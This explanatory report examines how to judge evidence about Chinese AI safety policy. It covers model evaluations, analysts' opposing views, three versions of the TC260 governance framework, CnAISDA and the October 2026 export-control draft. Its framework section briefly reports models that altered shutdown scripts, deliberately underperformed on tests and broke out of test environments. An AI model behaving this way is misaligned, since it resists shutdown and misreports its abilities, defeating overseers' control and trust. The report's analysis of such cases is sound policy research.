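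In the first results, the highest index recorded so far had risen over a year by 31% for cyberattacks, 38% for biological risks, 17% for chemical risks and 50% for loss of control. But this figure can never fall, and a single reckless developer can push it up. Trends for individual companies were quite different. DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and MiniMax rose early and then fell on cyber, biological and chemical risks, while Tencent's Hunyuan rose steeply on biological risks. Among American models, GPT and Claude stayed low throughout, and xAI's Grok rose sharply on loss of control. These results don't support a general claim that Chinese models are getting more dangerous.

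Concordia AI reported on 29 May 2026, in its first-quarter results, that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. It launched version 2.0 of the platform on 19 July, then reported on 12 August that risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. If Concordia changed the tests or the formula, some of the rise could come from that. A reader should check whether it ran the old models through the new version before concluding that models became several times riskier in one summer.

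#### The Shanghai framework

Concordia also wrote the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework with Shanghai AI Lab, which published it in July 2025. The framework sets yellow lines, which are early warnings, and red lines, which no model should cross, in seven areas:

- cyberattacks
- biological and chemical risks
- persuasion and manipulation
- AI research without human control
- deception
- self-replication
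- collusion between AI systems

A model below the yellow line is in the green zone and suitable for routine use. If a model is between the yellow and red lines, its developer should strengthen safeguards and limit access. If it is beyond the red line, the developer should suspend development or release.

In its first technical report, the laboratory tested 18 models and placed them all in the green and yellow zones. An update in February 2026, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), covered five risk areas instead of seven, so some results from 2025 may have no newer counterpart. According to AI Frontiers, the laboratory used Inspect, the evaluation software of Britain's AI Security Institute, which makes it easier for foreigners to repeat the work.

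The framework is a guide for developers, and its publication did not commit any company to follow it, so it would be a mistake to cite it as the missing safety framework of DeepSeek or Alibaba. The framework and Concordia's platform are not fully independent of each other, since Concordia's staff worked on both.

#### CAICT's tests and plans

CAICT's 2025 tests of 15 coding models are the most detailed published results from a body so close to a Chinese ministry. The tests covered nine Qwen models from Alibaba, four GLM models from Zhipu and two models from DeepSeek. CAICT rated one model a controllable risk, three low risk, nine medium and two high. According to AI Safety in China, people without expertise got working attack code in 32.7% of attempts, and 9.5% of the outputs could do real harm without any changes. The models resisted only 53.7% of requests to rewrite code for malicious purposes.

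An institute under a ministry had little reason to embarrass three leading Chinese companies, so these poor results are fairly believable. But most of the results don't name the model, so outsiders can't check claims such as CAICT's report that one Chinese model's harmful output rose by 200% under attack. By contrast, anyone with a copy of DeepSeek's R1 can test a finding by Peking University researchers, reported in ChinAI, that a short question about the distance between two paths in a tree made it reason endlessly.

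Ding's work also shows why counting announcements can mislead. In summer 2025 he reviewed three Chinese AI safety evaluations and called CAICT's the clear standout because it was updated regularly. A count of launches alone would have given all three the same weight.

Even CAICT appears to have planned more testing than it has published. In February 2026 it released version 2.0 of its benchmark, which added deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields. Concordia noted that CAICT's published results had narrowed in 2025 to hallucinations and coding models, and that the tests CAICT announced for the first half of 2026 covered only part of the new plan. The first results of 2026 covered AI agents on phones and other devices. Ding overlooked the coding tests, which shows why a careful search is needed before calling a benchmark inactive. The best evidence that a benchmark is active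 is a dated result for a recent model.

#### A British and American test

In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the British and American governments' AI testing bodies compared Moonshot's Kimi K3 with Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and leading American models. They tested Kimi K3 in July, within a week of its release.

One test, ExploitBench, gave the models 41 known flaws in the part of Chrome that runs web pages' code. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 24%. The other test was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert around 20 hours. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 step 11 and the best American models step 28.5.

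Kimi K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the two most capable models completed it six and seven times. A model with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45% could plausibly succeed once in ten attempts, so ten attempts are too few to put Kimi K3's rate at 10%. The model also started with access to the simulated network, which had no defenders and a deliberately built way in.

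The testers found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. They had switched off the American models' outer safeguards to measure those models' full ability. The results therefore compare the models' abilities, and readers can't use them to judge whose safeguards are better.

### Why the results disagree

| Evaluation | Chinese models | What it measured | Result | Can outsiders repeat it? |
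|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAICT, 2025 | 15 coding models from Alibaba, Zhipu and DeepSeek | Faulty code and help with malware | 1 controllable, 3 low, 9 medium and 2 high risk | Hardly; most results are anonymous |
| Concordia's platform, late 2025 | DeepSeek, Qwen, MiniMax, Hunyuan and others | Ability and safeguards in four risk areas | Falling for three families after early peaks; Hunyuan up on biology | Largely; it names its benchmarks |
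| Shanghai AI Lab, 2025 | Among 18 Chinese and foreign models | Warning signs in seven risk areas | Green and yellow zones; no red lines crossed | Partly; it used open evaluation software |
| UK AISI and CAISI, July 2026 | Kimi K3, GLM-5.2 | Ability to carry out cyberattacks | Well behind the best American models | ExploitBench is public |

The choice of questions can change a result even when the same people run the tests. In Concordia's first results, 40% of models refused more than four-fifths of the requests on one set of harmful biology questions, but only 15% did on another set. A report that cites either figure should name the test it came from.

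Chinese and foreign testers also tend to look for different things. CAICT observed that foreign evaluations emphasise frontier risks and malicious intentions, while Chinese ones concentrate on compliance with domestic laws, policies and values. When CAICT and the financial technology company Ant Group tested DeepSeek's R1, they found that 6% of its reasoning touched on sensitive categories and called this a new type of content security risk. HRIC's *Digital Rights Report July 2026* (2026) treats such content controls as censorship, and HRIC ran its own test of Kimi K3. The same answer could therefore do well in CAICT's test and badly in HRIC's.

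Some disagreements arise because one test measures a model's ability and another measures its willingness. In late 2025 CAICT rated most of the coding models it tested a medium risk or worse. Around the same time, Shanghai AI Lab and two partners published PACEbench, a set of more realistic hacking tasks. None of the seven leading models tested got past real defences such as web firewalls, and the researchers concluded that the models were not yet a significant threat. Both findings can be true because CAICT mostly tested whether a model would write attack code, while PACEbench tested whether it could break into a defended system.

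Two accurate descriptions of the same test result can seem to conflict if they use different measures of success. Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, which gives credit for partial progress, such as making the program crash. It achieved the most serious outcome, running code of the attacker's choice, in none of the 41 tasks, while the best models averaged 20.

Differences between model versions are the easiest to overlook. An American government evaluation in September 2025 found that agents built on DeepSeek were 12 times more likely than those built on American models to follow malicious instructions. Concordia's first results showed DeepSeek's risk falling. The American evaluation compared DeepSeek with its rivals on one kind of attack, while Concordia compared successive DeepSeek models, so DeepSeek could have improved and still been far behind. A company can also change the safeguards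 on its own service overnight. By 29 October, Concordia had reported that Kimi's help with cyberattacks had been curbed, so the July finding may no longer describe Moonshot's service. It is more likely to hold for copies of the original weights, which Moonshot can't update.

### Repeating a test

A reader without technical skills can ask a university group or a consultant to repeat a published test. The request should specify:

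1. the exact model and version, and whether to run the downloaded weights or the company's online service;
2. the same questions, in the original language, with a second run in English or Chinese if the claim is about both;
3. the same instructions, settings and number of attempts;
4. the same rule for what counts as a refusal or a success, tried by two people on a sample of answers;
5. a comparison model from another country, tested in the same way.

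People skip the fifth item most often. A Chinese model's failure to refuse 40% of harmful requests is less alarming if an American or French model fails on 45%. A small gap between two models may also disappear with more attempts.

Harmless tests, such as the question that trapped R1, are a sensible place to start. Tests for whether a model will produce working malware or details of dangerous pathogens are best left to specialists. If a repeated test gives a different result, the most likely causes are a new version, an added filter or a different scoring rule, which are worth ruling out before concluding that the original testers were wrong.

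## Weighing analysts who read the same evidence differently

Two analysts can agree on what a Chinese document contains, how to translate it and whether it binds anyone, and still disagree about how seriously Beijing takes frontier AI risks. Some think Chinese concern is real and rising. Others go further and think China's public statements already give foreign governments a basis for agreements. Sceptics reply that "safety" in Chinese policy chiefly means protecting Party rule, or that experts debate extreme risks while officials deal with more immediate problems.

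### Concern that is real and rising

In *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing*, Sheehan (2024) traces concern about AI safety from scientists to Party documents. In 2021 Gao Wen, a laboratory director who had led a Politburo study session on AI, argued in a co-written paper that self-improving AI would lead to catastrophe unless countermeasures were taken. The same year, an expert committee of the science ministry called for AI to stay under human control, and Xi repeated the demand in his Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023. Andrew Yao, a winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, signed joint warnings with Western scientists. Sheehan thinks such scientists matter more in China than in the United States, because academics fill the government's advisory bodies and company executives have less influence on the debate.

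Concordia holds a similar view. In a TIME essay called "China Is Taking AI Safety Seriously", its chief executive, Brian Tse, argues that the United States risks falling behind on safety policy by treating regulation as the enemy of competitiveness. Longterm Wiki keeps a copy of the essay. Concordia also counts research papers, and it found 57 Chinese papers on frontier safety in April 2026, up from around 36 in June 2025, according to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026). That is a rise of about 58%, but two months are weak evidence of a trend, since one conference deadline can change a monthly count.

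One objection is that speeches and papers are easy to produce, and that Chinese companies publish almost nothing about the safety of their models. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) relays a Reuters story about a count by the research firm SemiAnalysis. Nine leading Chinese developers released 857 models between 2021 and mid-September 2026. Of these, 31 had a published safety result that matched the specific model, and only nine had one at or before launch.

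These figures are bad for the companies, but they don't refute Sheehan, who was writing mainly about scientists and officials. The count also begins in 2021, when few developers anywhere published such results, and companies may test privately. A figure for 2026 alone would better show whether anything is improving.

Sheehan quoted a slogan that Chinese policy advisers like to use, "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security," and he never argued that safety had overtaken development.

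### Signals to build agreements on

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is an American non-profit that has long warned that superhuman AI could kill everyone. Its July 2026 memo, *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China*, collects statements that MIRI thinks show China wants to coordinate. Xi told the World AI Conference that month that governments must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang warned at Davos in 2025 that reckless competition would produce a "gray rhino", an obvious danger that everyone ignores. China's ambassador to the United Nations, Zhang Jun, told the Security Council in 2023 that people must be able to press the stop button at critical moments.

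This argument can hold even if Chinese leaders worry much less than MIRI does. A negotiator needs a counterpart who has publicly accepted that the danger exists and has agreed to something before. Xi did both in 2024, when he agreed with Joe Biden that AI should not control nuclear weapons.

The memo is weaker as evidence of what Beijing believes, because MIRI set out to collect encouraging statements and so left out discouraging ones. Its 12 entries are also less varied than they look, since one scientist, Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, appears in four of them. His signature on an open letter does not commit the government to anything.

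The likelihood ratio, the multiplier used earlier for rumours, also shows how much an official speech should change a reader's view. Suppose a government that feared losing control of AI would make such a speech 90% of the time, and one that mainly wanted influence over global rules would make it 60% of the time. The ratio is 90/60, or 1.5, so a reader who thought the fear was 50% likely to be real should move to 60%. Speechwriters in one government follow the same line, so most later speeches add very little. A reader who treated 12 speeches as independent would multiply the odds by 1.5 twelve times and end above 99%, which overstates the evidence. Sheehan made a similar point about the Bletchley Declaration of 2023, in which China and other governments called for cooperation on frontier AI. It placed no new requirements on its signatories, and Beijing had another reason to sign, because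 it feared exclusion from global rule-making.

In Hürriyet Daily News' *AI rivalry overshadows push for guardrails at Xi-Trump talks*, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, calls China's willingness to make and abide by robust commitments on AI safety "low". He accepts that the risks will eventually require cooperation. MIRI could answer that nobody has yet offered China a robust agreement.

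Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI* warns that support from two presidents gives "a channel rather than a process" unless each government has agencies that can test models, set thresholds and act on the results. Even sincere statements from leaders are not evidence that such agencies exist.

### Safety as protection of the regime

In 2025, China Media Project published a reply to the optimists by Alex Colville, who has since moved to ASPI. It names Sheehan, Scott Singer and Jack Clark, a co-founder of the American AI company Anthropic, who had written that "China cares about the same safety risks as us". Colville based the reply mainly on the 2025 standard for generative AI, which is de facto mandatory for chatbots. The standard requires a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, updated at least monthly. A set of sample questions,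 partly written by a body that helped draft the standard, treats advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power.

Colville then asked chatbots from Zhipu, DeepSeek and Alibaba, in English, to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. Zhipu's and DeepSeek's replied only that the government was working hard to protect the culture of every ethnic group. Alibaba's recommended both government-sponsored programmes and others. Three answers to one question are a small sample, but readers can repeat the test, which they cannot do with a speech.

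More recent evidence comes from an essay that Minister of State Security Chen Yixin published in September 2026, which Lee (2026) describes in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*, written for the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank. Chen listed six categories of AI risk, beginning with political security, which included hostile forces using fake video and automated accounts to stir up unrest. He proposed stronger Party leadership, better monitoring and home-grown technology, but not slower development. Lee concludes that the main Chinese argument is about control against speed, rather than safety against speed as in the United States. Lee also asks whose control Xi means when he calls for "human control" of AI.

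A state security minister could be expected to start with political security, so his order of priorities is only modest evidence of what the rest of the government prioritizes. Lee also accepts that a community of Chinese experts works on frontier risks, but thinks it has far less authority than the security and industrial ministries. Colville wrote that some of the standard's 31 risks match international ones.

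The two camps are closer than their exchange suggests. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, call control of politically sensitive content the core driver of China's binding AI rules and expect it to remain so. Colville is right about those rules, and Sheehan and Singer do not dispute it. The two camps disagree about whether officials have added a second concern, and rules on chatbot content can't settle that question.

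### Present problems first

Patrick Zhang's account in Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* (May 2026) rests more on conversations than on documents. It draws on his part in Track II talks, which are unofficial meetings between experts from two countries. He found that Chinese policymakers and industry people were thinking mostly about American chip restrictions, model registration, content rules, AI companions and copyright, while the Americans wanted to discuss catastrophic risks and AI agents that escape control.

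Some Chinese experts asked why a country without a federal AI law should lead a conversation about safety. The American participants replied by pointing to state laws and consumer protection rules, and argued that governments cannot wait for a disaster before they prepare for it. Several Chinese concerns were about the Americans rather than the technology, including that joint testing might become a way to spy on Chinese companies and that a future Congress might undo whatever a president had signed.

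Other evidence fits this account. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, July 2026) describes a state-led benchmark for problems such as data leaks and hallucinations (false statements that a model makes up). In November 2025, an expert group of the World Internet Conference, which the CAC organises, published a report with around 40 contributors that warned of risks to human survival. But AI Safety in China noticed that the official accounts of the conference's opening and plenary sessions barely mentioned AI, and concluded that experts were still driving the discussion of frontier risks.

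Zhang's account has two weaknesses: outsiders cannot check what people told him, and he wrote it two months before Xi spoke in Shanghai about loss of control. The list of present problems has also grown. Zhang himself thought that Mythos, an Anthropic model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, had done more to revive official talks than years of abstract debate. Even officials who deal only with present problems will deal with AI-enabled cyberattacks once they become one.

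### One framework, three versions

TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework is a good test of all four views because the same committee has published a version every September since 2024. The CAC has overseen the series, and none of the versions is binding.

| | 1.0 (2024) | 2.0 (2025) | 3.0 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | An extreme future case in which AI becomes self-aware and escapes control | Humans keep the final decision; circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations | Reported cases of models that resisted shutdown, hid their abilities or broke out of tests; a warning about self-improvement |
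| Misuse | AI could help non-experts design or obtain nuclear, biological or chemical weapons and missiles | Terrorists could get such knowledge through AI; developers should keep sensitive data out of training | Complex cyberattacks from plain-language orders; agents that start attacks without an order |
| Open models | Little | Criminals could more easily train malicious models | Users can remove safeguards, and developers cannot repair every copy |
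| Grading of risks | Only the idea of grading AI systems | Five levels, from low to extremely serious | Grades by use, intelligence and scale |
| Main addition | The first list of risks | Effects on jobs and society; advice for each stage of a system's life | AI agents and robots |

#### The 2024 and 2025 versions

Analysts disagree even about the structure of the framework's first version. Geopolitechs lists three types of risk in it: inherent, application and derivative, the last meaning indirect effects on society. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, by a project that places a European standards expert in China, lists only the first two and dates the derivative type to 2025. China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), an interview with the law scholar Wen Yuheng, agrees with SESEC. Zhang probably applied the later headings to the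 earlier text, which already covered some social and ethical risks under application risks. Readers can settle the question by checking the contents page of TC260's own English version of the *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024).

The mistake matters a little, because a reader who relied on it would miss one of the main changes in 2025. Concordia AI found a "substantial treatment of frontier AI risks" in the first version, while Zhang called that version a "declaration" and the second the instruction manual. Both descriptions are fair, because the first version mentioned severe risks but gave developers less detail than the second about what to do.

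Analysts of the second version mainly disagreed about its intended audience. If TC260 wrote it for Chinese officials and companies, it is better evidence of what they will have to do than if TC260 wrote it for foreigners, in which case it is mostly diplomacy. Sheehan and Singer set out both cases. The framework cites Xi's global initiative, and TC260 published an English version beside the Chinese, which suggest a foreign audience. But TC260 released it at a domestic cybersecurity event, a week before the United Nations General Assembly, where China promoted a different AI initiative. Ten days after the release, TC260 invited organisations to help draft a formal standard on grading risks. The first version had led to a draft plan for technical standards within four months. Sheehan and Singer concluded that the main audience was domestic, and the later draft standard on grading risks supports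 their conclusion.

They were less impressed by the remedies. The framework proposed only stronger assessment to address the danger that flaws in an open model will spread to everything built on it, and they called this unsatisfying.

#### The 2026 version

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) treats loss of control much more concretely. In the preface, TC260 warns that AI already shows signs of improving itself at an accelerating rate, which may outpace people's ability to predict and control it. A box describes models that altered a shutdown script to keep working, deliberately performed worse when they noticed a test, or broke out of a test environment into real outside systems. TC260 attributes these cases to industry reports, so they are not evidence of Chinese testing. A separate appendix on AI agents takes up about nine of the Chinese text's 48 pages.

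Readers who think concern is rising can cite this document, but so can sceptics. Its opening principles make promoting AI innovation the first priority. Its list of inherent risks includes export controls by "individual countries", which clearly means the United States, so anquan here covers trade disputes as well as models escaping human control. Several passages concern illegal output, which in China includes political content.

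The fifth principle repeats the Party's agreed wording, so it isn't independent support for Xi's July speech. It calls for a system of laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response, to prevent abuse and keep AI under human control. MIRI's memo quotes Xi using the same list in the same order two months earlier, and parts of the list go back to the Politburo's statement of April 2025. The repetition shows that the wording has moved from a leader's speech into a technical committee's guidance, which is how Chinese policy often develops. The descriptions of models that deceive their testers are better evidence of what the drafters worry about, because they go well beyond the agreed wording.

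The institutions behind the text also changed. China's national cyber emergency centre, CNCERT, organised work on the second version. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), a reprint of the CAC's notice, lists the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies and the CAC's own centre for data and technology support first among the bodies behind the third version. That may mean the regulator has taken a closer interest, or it may be a routine change of staff.

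TC260 released the framework on 14 September 2026. Lim (2026), in *China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms*, reports that a Foreign Ministry spokesman rebuked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, the same day for an essay on the dangers of AI. Amodei had also described AI development as a race between democracies and authoritarian states. Lim's headline fits both events, since Chinese officials can take loss of control seriously and still reject a plan that would preserve an American lead. Read alone, the rebuke could suggest that Beijing thinks the risks are invented, and the framework could suggest that it agrees with Amodei.

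The framework's practical effect is still uncertain. Wen told state television that regulators may use it as a benchmark when they supervise products. Until one does, the three versions support only the conclusion that the experts and officials who draft the framework have become more worried about frontier risks, and more specific about them, in each of the past two years. The documents cannot show how the same officials would choose if a safety measure threatened to delay an important Chinese model.

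### CnAISDA: an institute, a network or a diplomatic front

A group of leading Chinese institutions launched CnAISDA in February 2025, alongside the AI Action Summit in Paris. MIRI's memo gives the founding date as June 2025. Singer and colleagues published their study of the association that June, and the memo cites the study in its next footnote, so MIRI may have confused the two dates.

AI Frontiers published a shorter article by the same three researchers, so the two pieces count as one source. The article lists the association's leading figures. Fu Ying, a former vice-minister of foreign affairs, has been its main public voice. Andrew Yao gives it scientific standing, and Xue Lan, who advises the State Council, connects it to policymakers. The members include Tsinghua University, Shanghai AI Lab, CAICT and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. The association's founders used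 the Chinese word for "network" in its name, and that word describes it better than "association" does.

It is hard to say whether CnAISDA is a Chinese AI safety institute. Concordia AI reported that the founders presented it as China's counterpart to such institutes, and MIRI simply calls it one. CnAISDA was built from existing bodies, but so were the Canadian and French institutes, so its structure does not rule this out. But Sheehan had defined the core job of the British and American institutes as testing advanced models. CnAISDA's members do test models, but they did so before it existed. In 2025 it had no dedicated staff, no budget of its own and no website in Chinese.

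The association's official standing is also unclear. An official of the National Development and Reform Commission publicly confirmed that the government backs it, which is stronger evidence than its leaders' own word, but backing does not by itself give it authority over companies. Singer and his co-authors found a platform for talking to foreigners, not the domestic model-testing body that many observers had expected to follow from the Third Plenum's call for AI oversight. They wrote that a larger domestic role would be stronger evidence of concern among China's leaders. It is therefore accurate to call the association "China's representative among AI safety institutes", but calling it "China's AI safety institute" suggests powers that nobody has shown it to have.

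In September 2025, Zhang forecast that a world AI organisation would replace CnAISDA. Premier Li Qiang had proposed such a body two months earlier. Xi repeated the proposal in the autumn, though Concordia AI found that details were still sparse. The World AI Cooperation Organization followed in July 2026.

The forecast was partly right. The third framework's principle on international cooperation names the new organisation and no other body, which suggests that it now comes first in Chinese diplomacy. But according to Graylin, its main work is in developing countries. It has not taken over a safety institute's testing work, and CnAISDA did little testing to begin with. A joint safety test or a shared incident report from either body would be better evidence of that body's role than another conference.

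### How one ranking can support both sides

On 24 November 2025 CAICT published a report that ranks AI risks by how urgently they need government action. It judges urgency by how severe the harm would be, how likely it is, and how mature the technology is. Severe risks that already appear in current systems get high priority. Data leaks from chatbots in certain industries get medium priority because they are likely but less severe. Loss of control over human-level AI gets "medium-low" because CAICT considers it extremely severe but unlikely in the near term.

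CAICT, a Chinese government think tank, judged that loss of control could cause very severe harm but was unlikely soon. It gave the risk medium-to-low priority and advised the authorities to monitor it over the long term and prepare technically. A sceptic could accurately report only the priority, and an optimist only the severity and the advice, but either account would mislead a reader who saw no other. A fair summary includes the likelihood, severity, priority and advice.

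The ranking also depends on how CAICT combined its criteria. Suppose, with invented numbers, that chatbot leaks cause 1 unit of harm and have a 90% chance of happening this year, while loss of control would cause 1,000,000 units and has a 0.01% chance. Multiplying harm by likelihood gives 0.9 for the leaks and 100 for loss of control, so a risk analyst using this method would rank loss of control far higher. CAICT ranked it lower, which suggests that it gave more weight to likelihood and maturity. That is reasonable for deciding what to regulate this year, since officials can order a company to fix a leak today, but it makes the ranking a poor guide to which danger CAICT thinks is worse.

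AI Safety in China reported both the ranking and the advice to prepare. It also pointed out that the report did not discuss chemical, biological or nuclear risks, though CAICT's president, Yu Xiaohui, had stressed them in public. A search for quotations would not turn up this omission. Agencies outside CAICT's ministry may rank the same risks differently.

Ten months after CAICT published its 2025 ranking, TC260 described models that had already resisted shutdown and broken out of tests. By CAICT's own criteria, severe behaviour should move up the list once it appears in current systems, so anyone quoting the 2025 ranking as China's present view should first look for a newer one.

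### Four questions to ask of any analyst

A reader can start by checking what each analyst counts as safety. Colville includes political censorship and Sheehan, in his 2024 article, mostly does not, so they can describe the same rule correctly and reach opposite conclusions. The reader can then list the documents each analyst relies on. Speeches to foreign audiences tend to make China look cooperative, binding rules make it look preoccupied with content, and expert reports make it look worried about catastrophe.

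Past predictions show which analysts understood the system well enough to foresee what would happen next. It is most useful, though, to know what evidence would change an analyst's mind, and surprisingly few say so in print. Sheehan did in 2024, when he named two signs to watch for, a Chinese institute that tests frontier models and rules that require companies to pass such tests. In Axios' *Trump's China trip revives debate on global AI guardrails* (2026), an analyst who thought Beijing had used earlier talks mainly to gather information said she would believe new talks were real if China sent technical experts rather than the diplomats it had often sent before.

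| View | What it mostly counts as safety | Evidence it relies on | What should weaken it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concern is real and rising | Catastrophic risks from advanced models | Scientists' papers, Party documents, TC260's frameworks | Binding standards keep leaving out tests that the frameworks recommend |
| Signals are promising | Loss of control and military use | Statements to foreign audiences | Beijing refuses a specific offer that binds both sides equally |
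| Safety protects the regime | Political control as well as harm to users | Binding rules, standards, chatbot answers | A rule makes companies test for loss of control before release |
| Present problems come first | Whatever regulators face now | Talks with officials and companies | A regulator delays a model over a harm that has not yet happened |

The last column is mostly inferred from the arguments, since their advocates seldom state a test. AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026), which summarises reports by Bloomberg and others, describes planned Chinese standards that would cover AI systems from development to use. These standards may provide a test fairly soon, though the reports give no timetable. If the final standards require developers to test for loss of control, Colville's account will need revising. If the drafters drop that subject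 again, as they did from the 2025 standard, the optimists' view will be harder to defend.

### Predictions and outcomes

The outcomes below run to 5 December 2026.

| Date | Prediction | Outcome | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Sheehan: a draft AI law could appear in late 2023 or 2024 | No official draft | Wrong |
| August 2024 | Sheehan: safety work will probably grow alongside AI capabilities | More research papers; published results for only 3.6% of Chinese model releases since 2021 | Right for research, doubtful for companies |
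| September 2025 | Geopolitechs: a world AI organisation will replace CnAISDA | Founded in July 2026, mainly to help developing countries | Partly right |
| October 2025 | Sheehan and Singer: China will turn its framework into binding standards much faster than the United States | Draft standard on grading risks by July 2026 | Right about speed; binding force unproven |
| October 2025 | Sheehan and Singer: control of content will stay in front | The state security minister put political security first in September 2026 | Right so far |
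| Late 2025 | AI Safety in China: the World Internet Conference report could shape the CAC's views | The 2026 framework calls for research into shared rules on catastrophic risks | Consistent, but the cause is unknown |
| May 2026 | McGuire: China has little willingness to make and keep robust commitments | A dialogue and an incident channel, without binding limits on AI | Consistent, but hardly tested |
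| September 2026 | Wen: regulators may use the third framework as a benchmark | Less than three months have passed | Too early |

Eight entries are too few to rank the analysts, and their predictions were not equally hard. A prediction that something "could" or "may" happen is almost impossible to get wrong. Zhang named a particular organisation and result, so he deserves some credit for making a forecast that could fail. Sheehan has predicted the direction of policy better than its timing. A reader who keeps such a table should record each prediction on the day it appears, along with a date to check it by, because it is easy to remember only the ones that came true.

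## A worked case: the AI export controls of October 2026

The claim that China is closing off its open AI models first appeared in news reports in July 2026. On 16 October, two ministries proposed export controls on AI technology, which seemed to confirm the claim. Many foreign companies and researchers build on Chinese open models, whose weights anyone can download.

The claim is too vague to check as it stands. China could withdraw weights that are already online, stop companies from publishing new ones, or cut foreigners off from Chinese chatbots and paid online services. It could also impose no ban and instead require companies to ask for permission first. Each possibility needs to be checked separately because the evidence for each is different.

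### The July reports

On 7 July Reuters reported that Chinese authorities had talked to large technology companies about limiting foreign access to the country's most advanced models. AsiaOne reported in October, in what appears to be another Reuters story, that the companies included Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, and that the limits might cover unreleased models. On 21 July the Financial Times reported that officials were considering tighter export controls on advanced models. Both July reports relied on unnamed sources and described talks rather than a decision.

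It is hard to say whether the two reports were independent. When Reuters relayed what was evidently the Financial Times story, it said it could not immediately verify it. Reuters also asked chip companies for comment, along with some of the companies in its own report, so the Financial Times probably had some information of its own. But news agencies often say they cannot verify a rival's scoop, and the two reports could still have shared an informant. Using the invented figures given earlier for rumours, the chance that officials were discussing limits would be between 50% and 80%, given both reports. The reports were much weaker evidence of what officials would decide.

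The more careful analysts made this distinction over the summer. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls*, a short article for people who build AI products, stressed that there was no decision or published regulation, only reported meetings led by the commerce ministry and an unofficial proposal from a roundtable of legal scholars. The options ranged from light registration for basic tools to keeping the most capable future models inside China. Gradient Flow advised readers to keep a backup provider and to watch how Chinese labs released their next models.

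Jamestown's August article covered the scholars' ideas in more detail. The October text best fits one of Graylin's explanations for the labs' calm in July, that the planned restriction was narrower than it sounded. The commerce ministry said in October that it had listened to major companies before publishing the draft. This gives the July reports some official support, although the ministry did not name the companies or say when it consulted them.

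### Finding the text

The primary source, *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026) ("Ministry of Commerce and Ministry of Science and Technology Announcement No. 48 of 2026"), is easy to find by its number. The commerce ministry (MOFCOM) posted it on its website at 16:00 on 16 October. Four minutes later Xinhua published a full copy with both attachments, *两部门就修订中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录公开征求意见* (2026), a useful backup if the ministry's site does not open.

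The announcement is short and contains no technical thresholds for AI. It refers readers for those to Annex 1, whose title ends in 征求意见稿 (draft for comment). Annex 2 is a registration form. Both annexes are .wps files, a format used by the Chinese office program WPS Office, so a foreign reader may stop at the main page.

A reader also needs the ministry's questions and answers, which CCTV News published as *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026). They explain how the ministry would treat new open models and online services, which the announcement does not cover. A spokesperson's answers have less legal weight than the announcement, and the final rules could differ, but these answers are still the best evidence of how the ministry intends to apply the controls.

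Xinhua published a summary of the answers that evening, *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (2026). The summary kept the passages on open models and online services but left out the answer on registration, so someone who read only the summary would not learn that exporters must decide for themselves whether their technology is on the list.

### Two instruments in one announcement

Announcement No. 48 combines a proposal with a duty that already binds companies. The test of legal force gives a different answer for each.

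| | Draft catalogue | Registration duty |
|---|---|---|
| Status on 16 October | Open for comment until 15 November | In force from that day |
| Scope | 40 technologies: 23 in AI, 12 in solar power, 5 in biomedicine | Exports of the same technologies |
| What exporters must do | Nothing yet; once it is in force, stop exporting 14 technologies and get a licence for 26 | Register before exporting |
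| Does an official have to agree? | Yes, though some licences would be automatic | The announcement mentions no approval |
| How long it lasts | Until the ministries revise it again | Until the revised catalogue takes effect |

The catalogue in Annex 1 is therefore only a draft, but it already determines which exports companies have to register. It is wrong to call the whole package "proposed", because the registration duty already applies. It is also wrong to say that the controls "took effect" on 16 October, because the bans and licences did not.

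A company has to register before it transfers ownership of a listed technology abroad, licenses it for use abroad, or comes under a foreign owner or controller. The ministry can add other situations by notice. Exports that had begun but not finished by 16 October must also be registered. The company must identify itself and the recipient, and state the country, the technology, its use and the expected value.

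These questions suit a sale better than an open release, which has no single recipient and usually no price. The announcement does not list open releases among the situations that require registration. But a licence that lets anyone in the world use a model looks a lot like licensing for use abroad, and at least two companies seem to have treated it that way.

The rule on foreign owners would cover a deal like Meta's attempt to buy Manus, an AI agent company that moved its headquarters from China to Singapore in 2025. *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (Rong, 2026), an article in the magazine Nanfengchuang (南风窗), reports that in April 2026 China's planning agency ordered the parties to cancel the sale. Rong argues that this case pushed the government towards permanent rules. That is plausible, but the ministry did not mention Manus in its explanation.

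Three Chinese terms in these documents are easy to misread. 限制 ("restricted") means that an export needs a licence, whereas a ban is 禁止. 登记 means registration, while a licence is 许可. In the announcement, 经批准 ("with approval") refers to the ministries' authority to issue the document, not to any approval that companies need to register.

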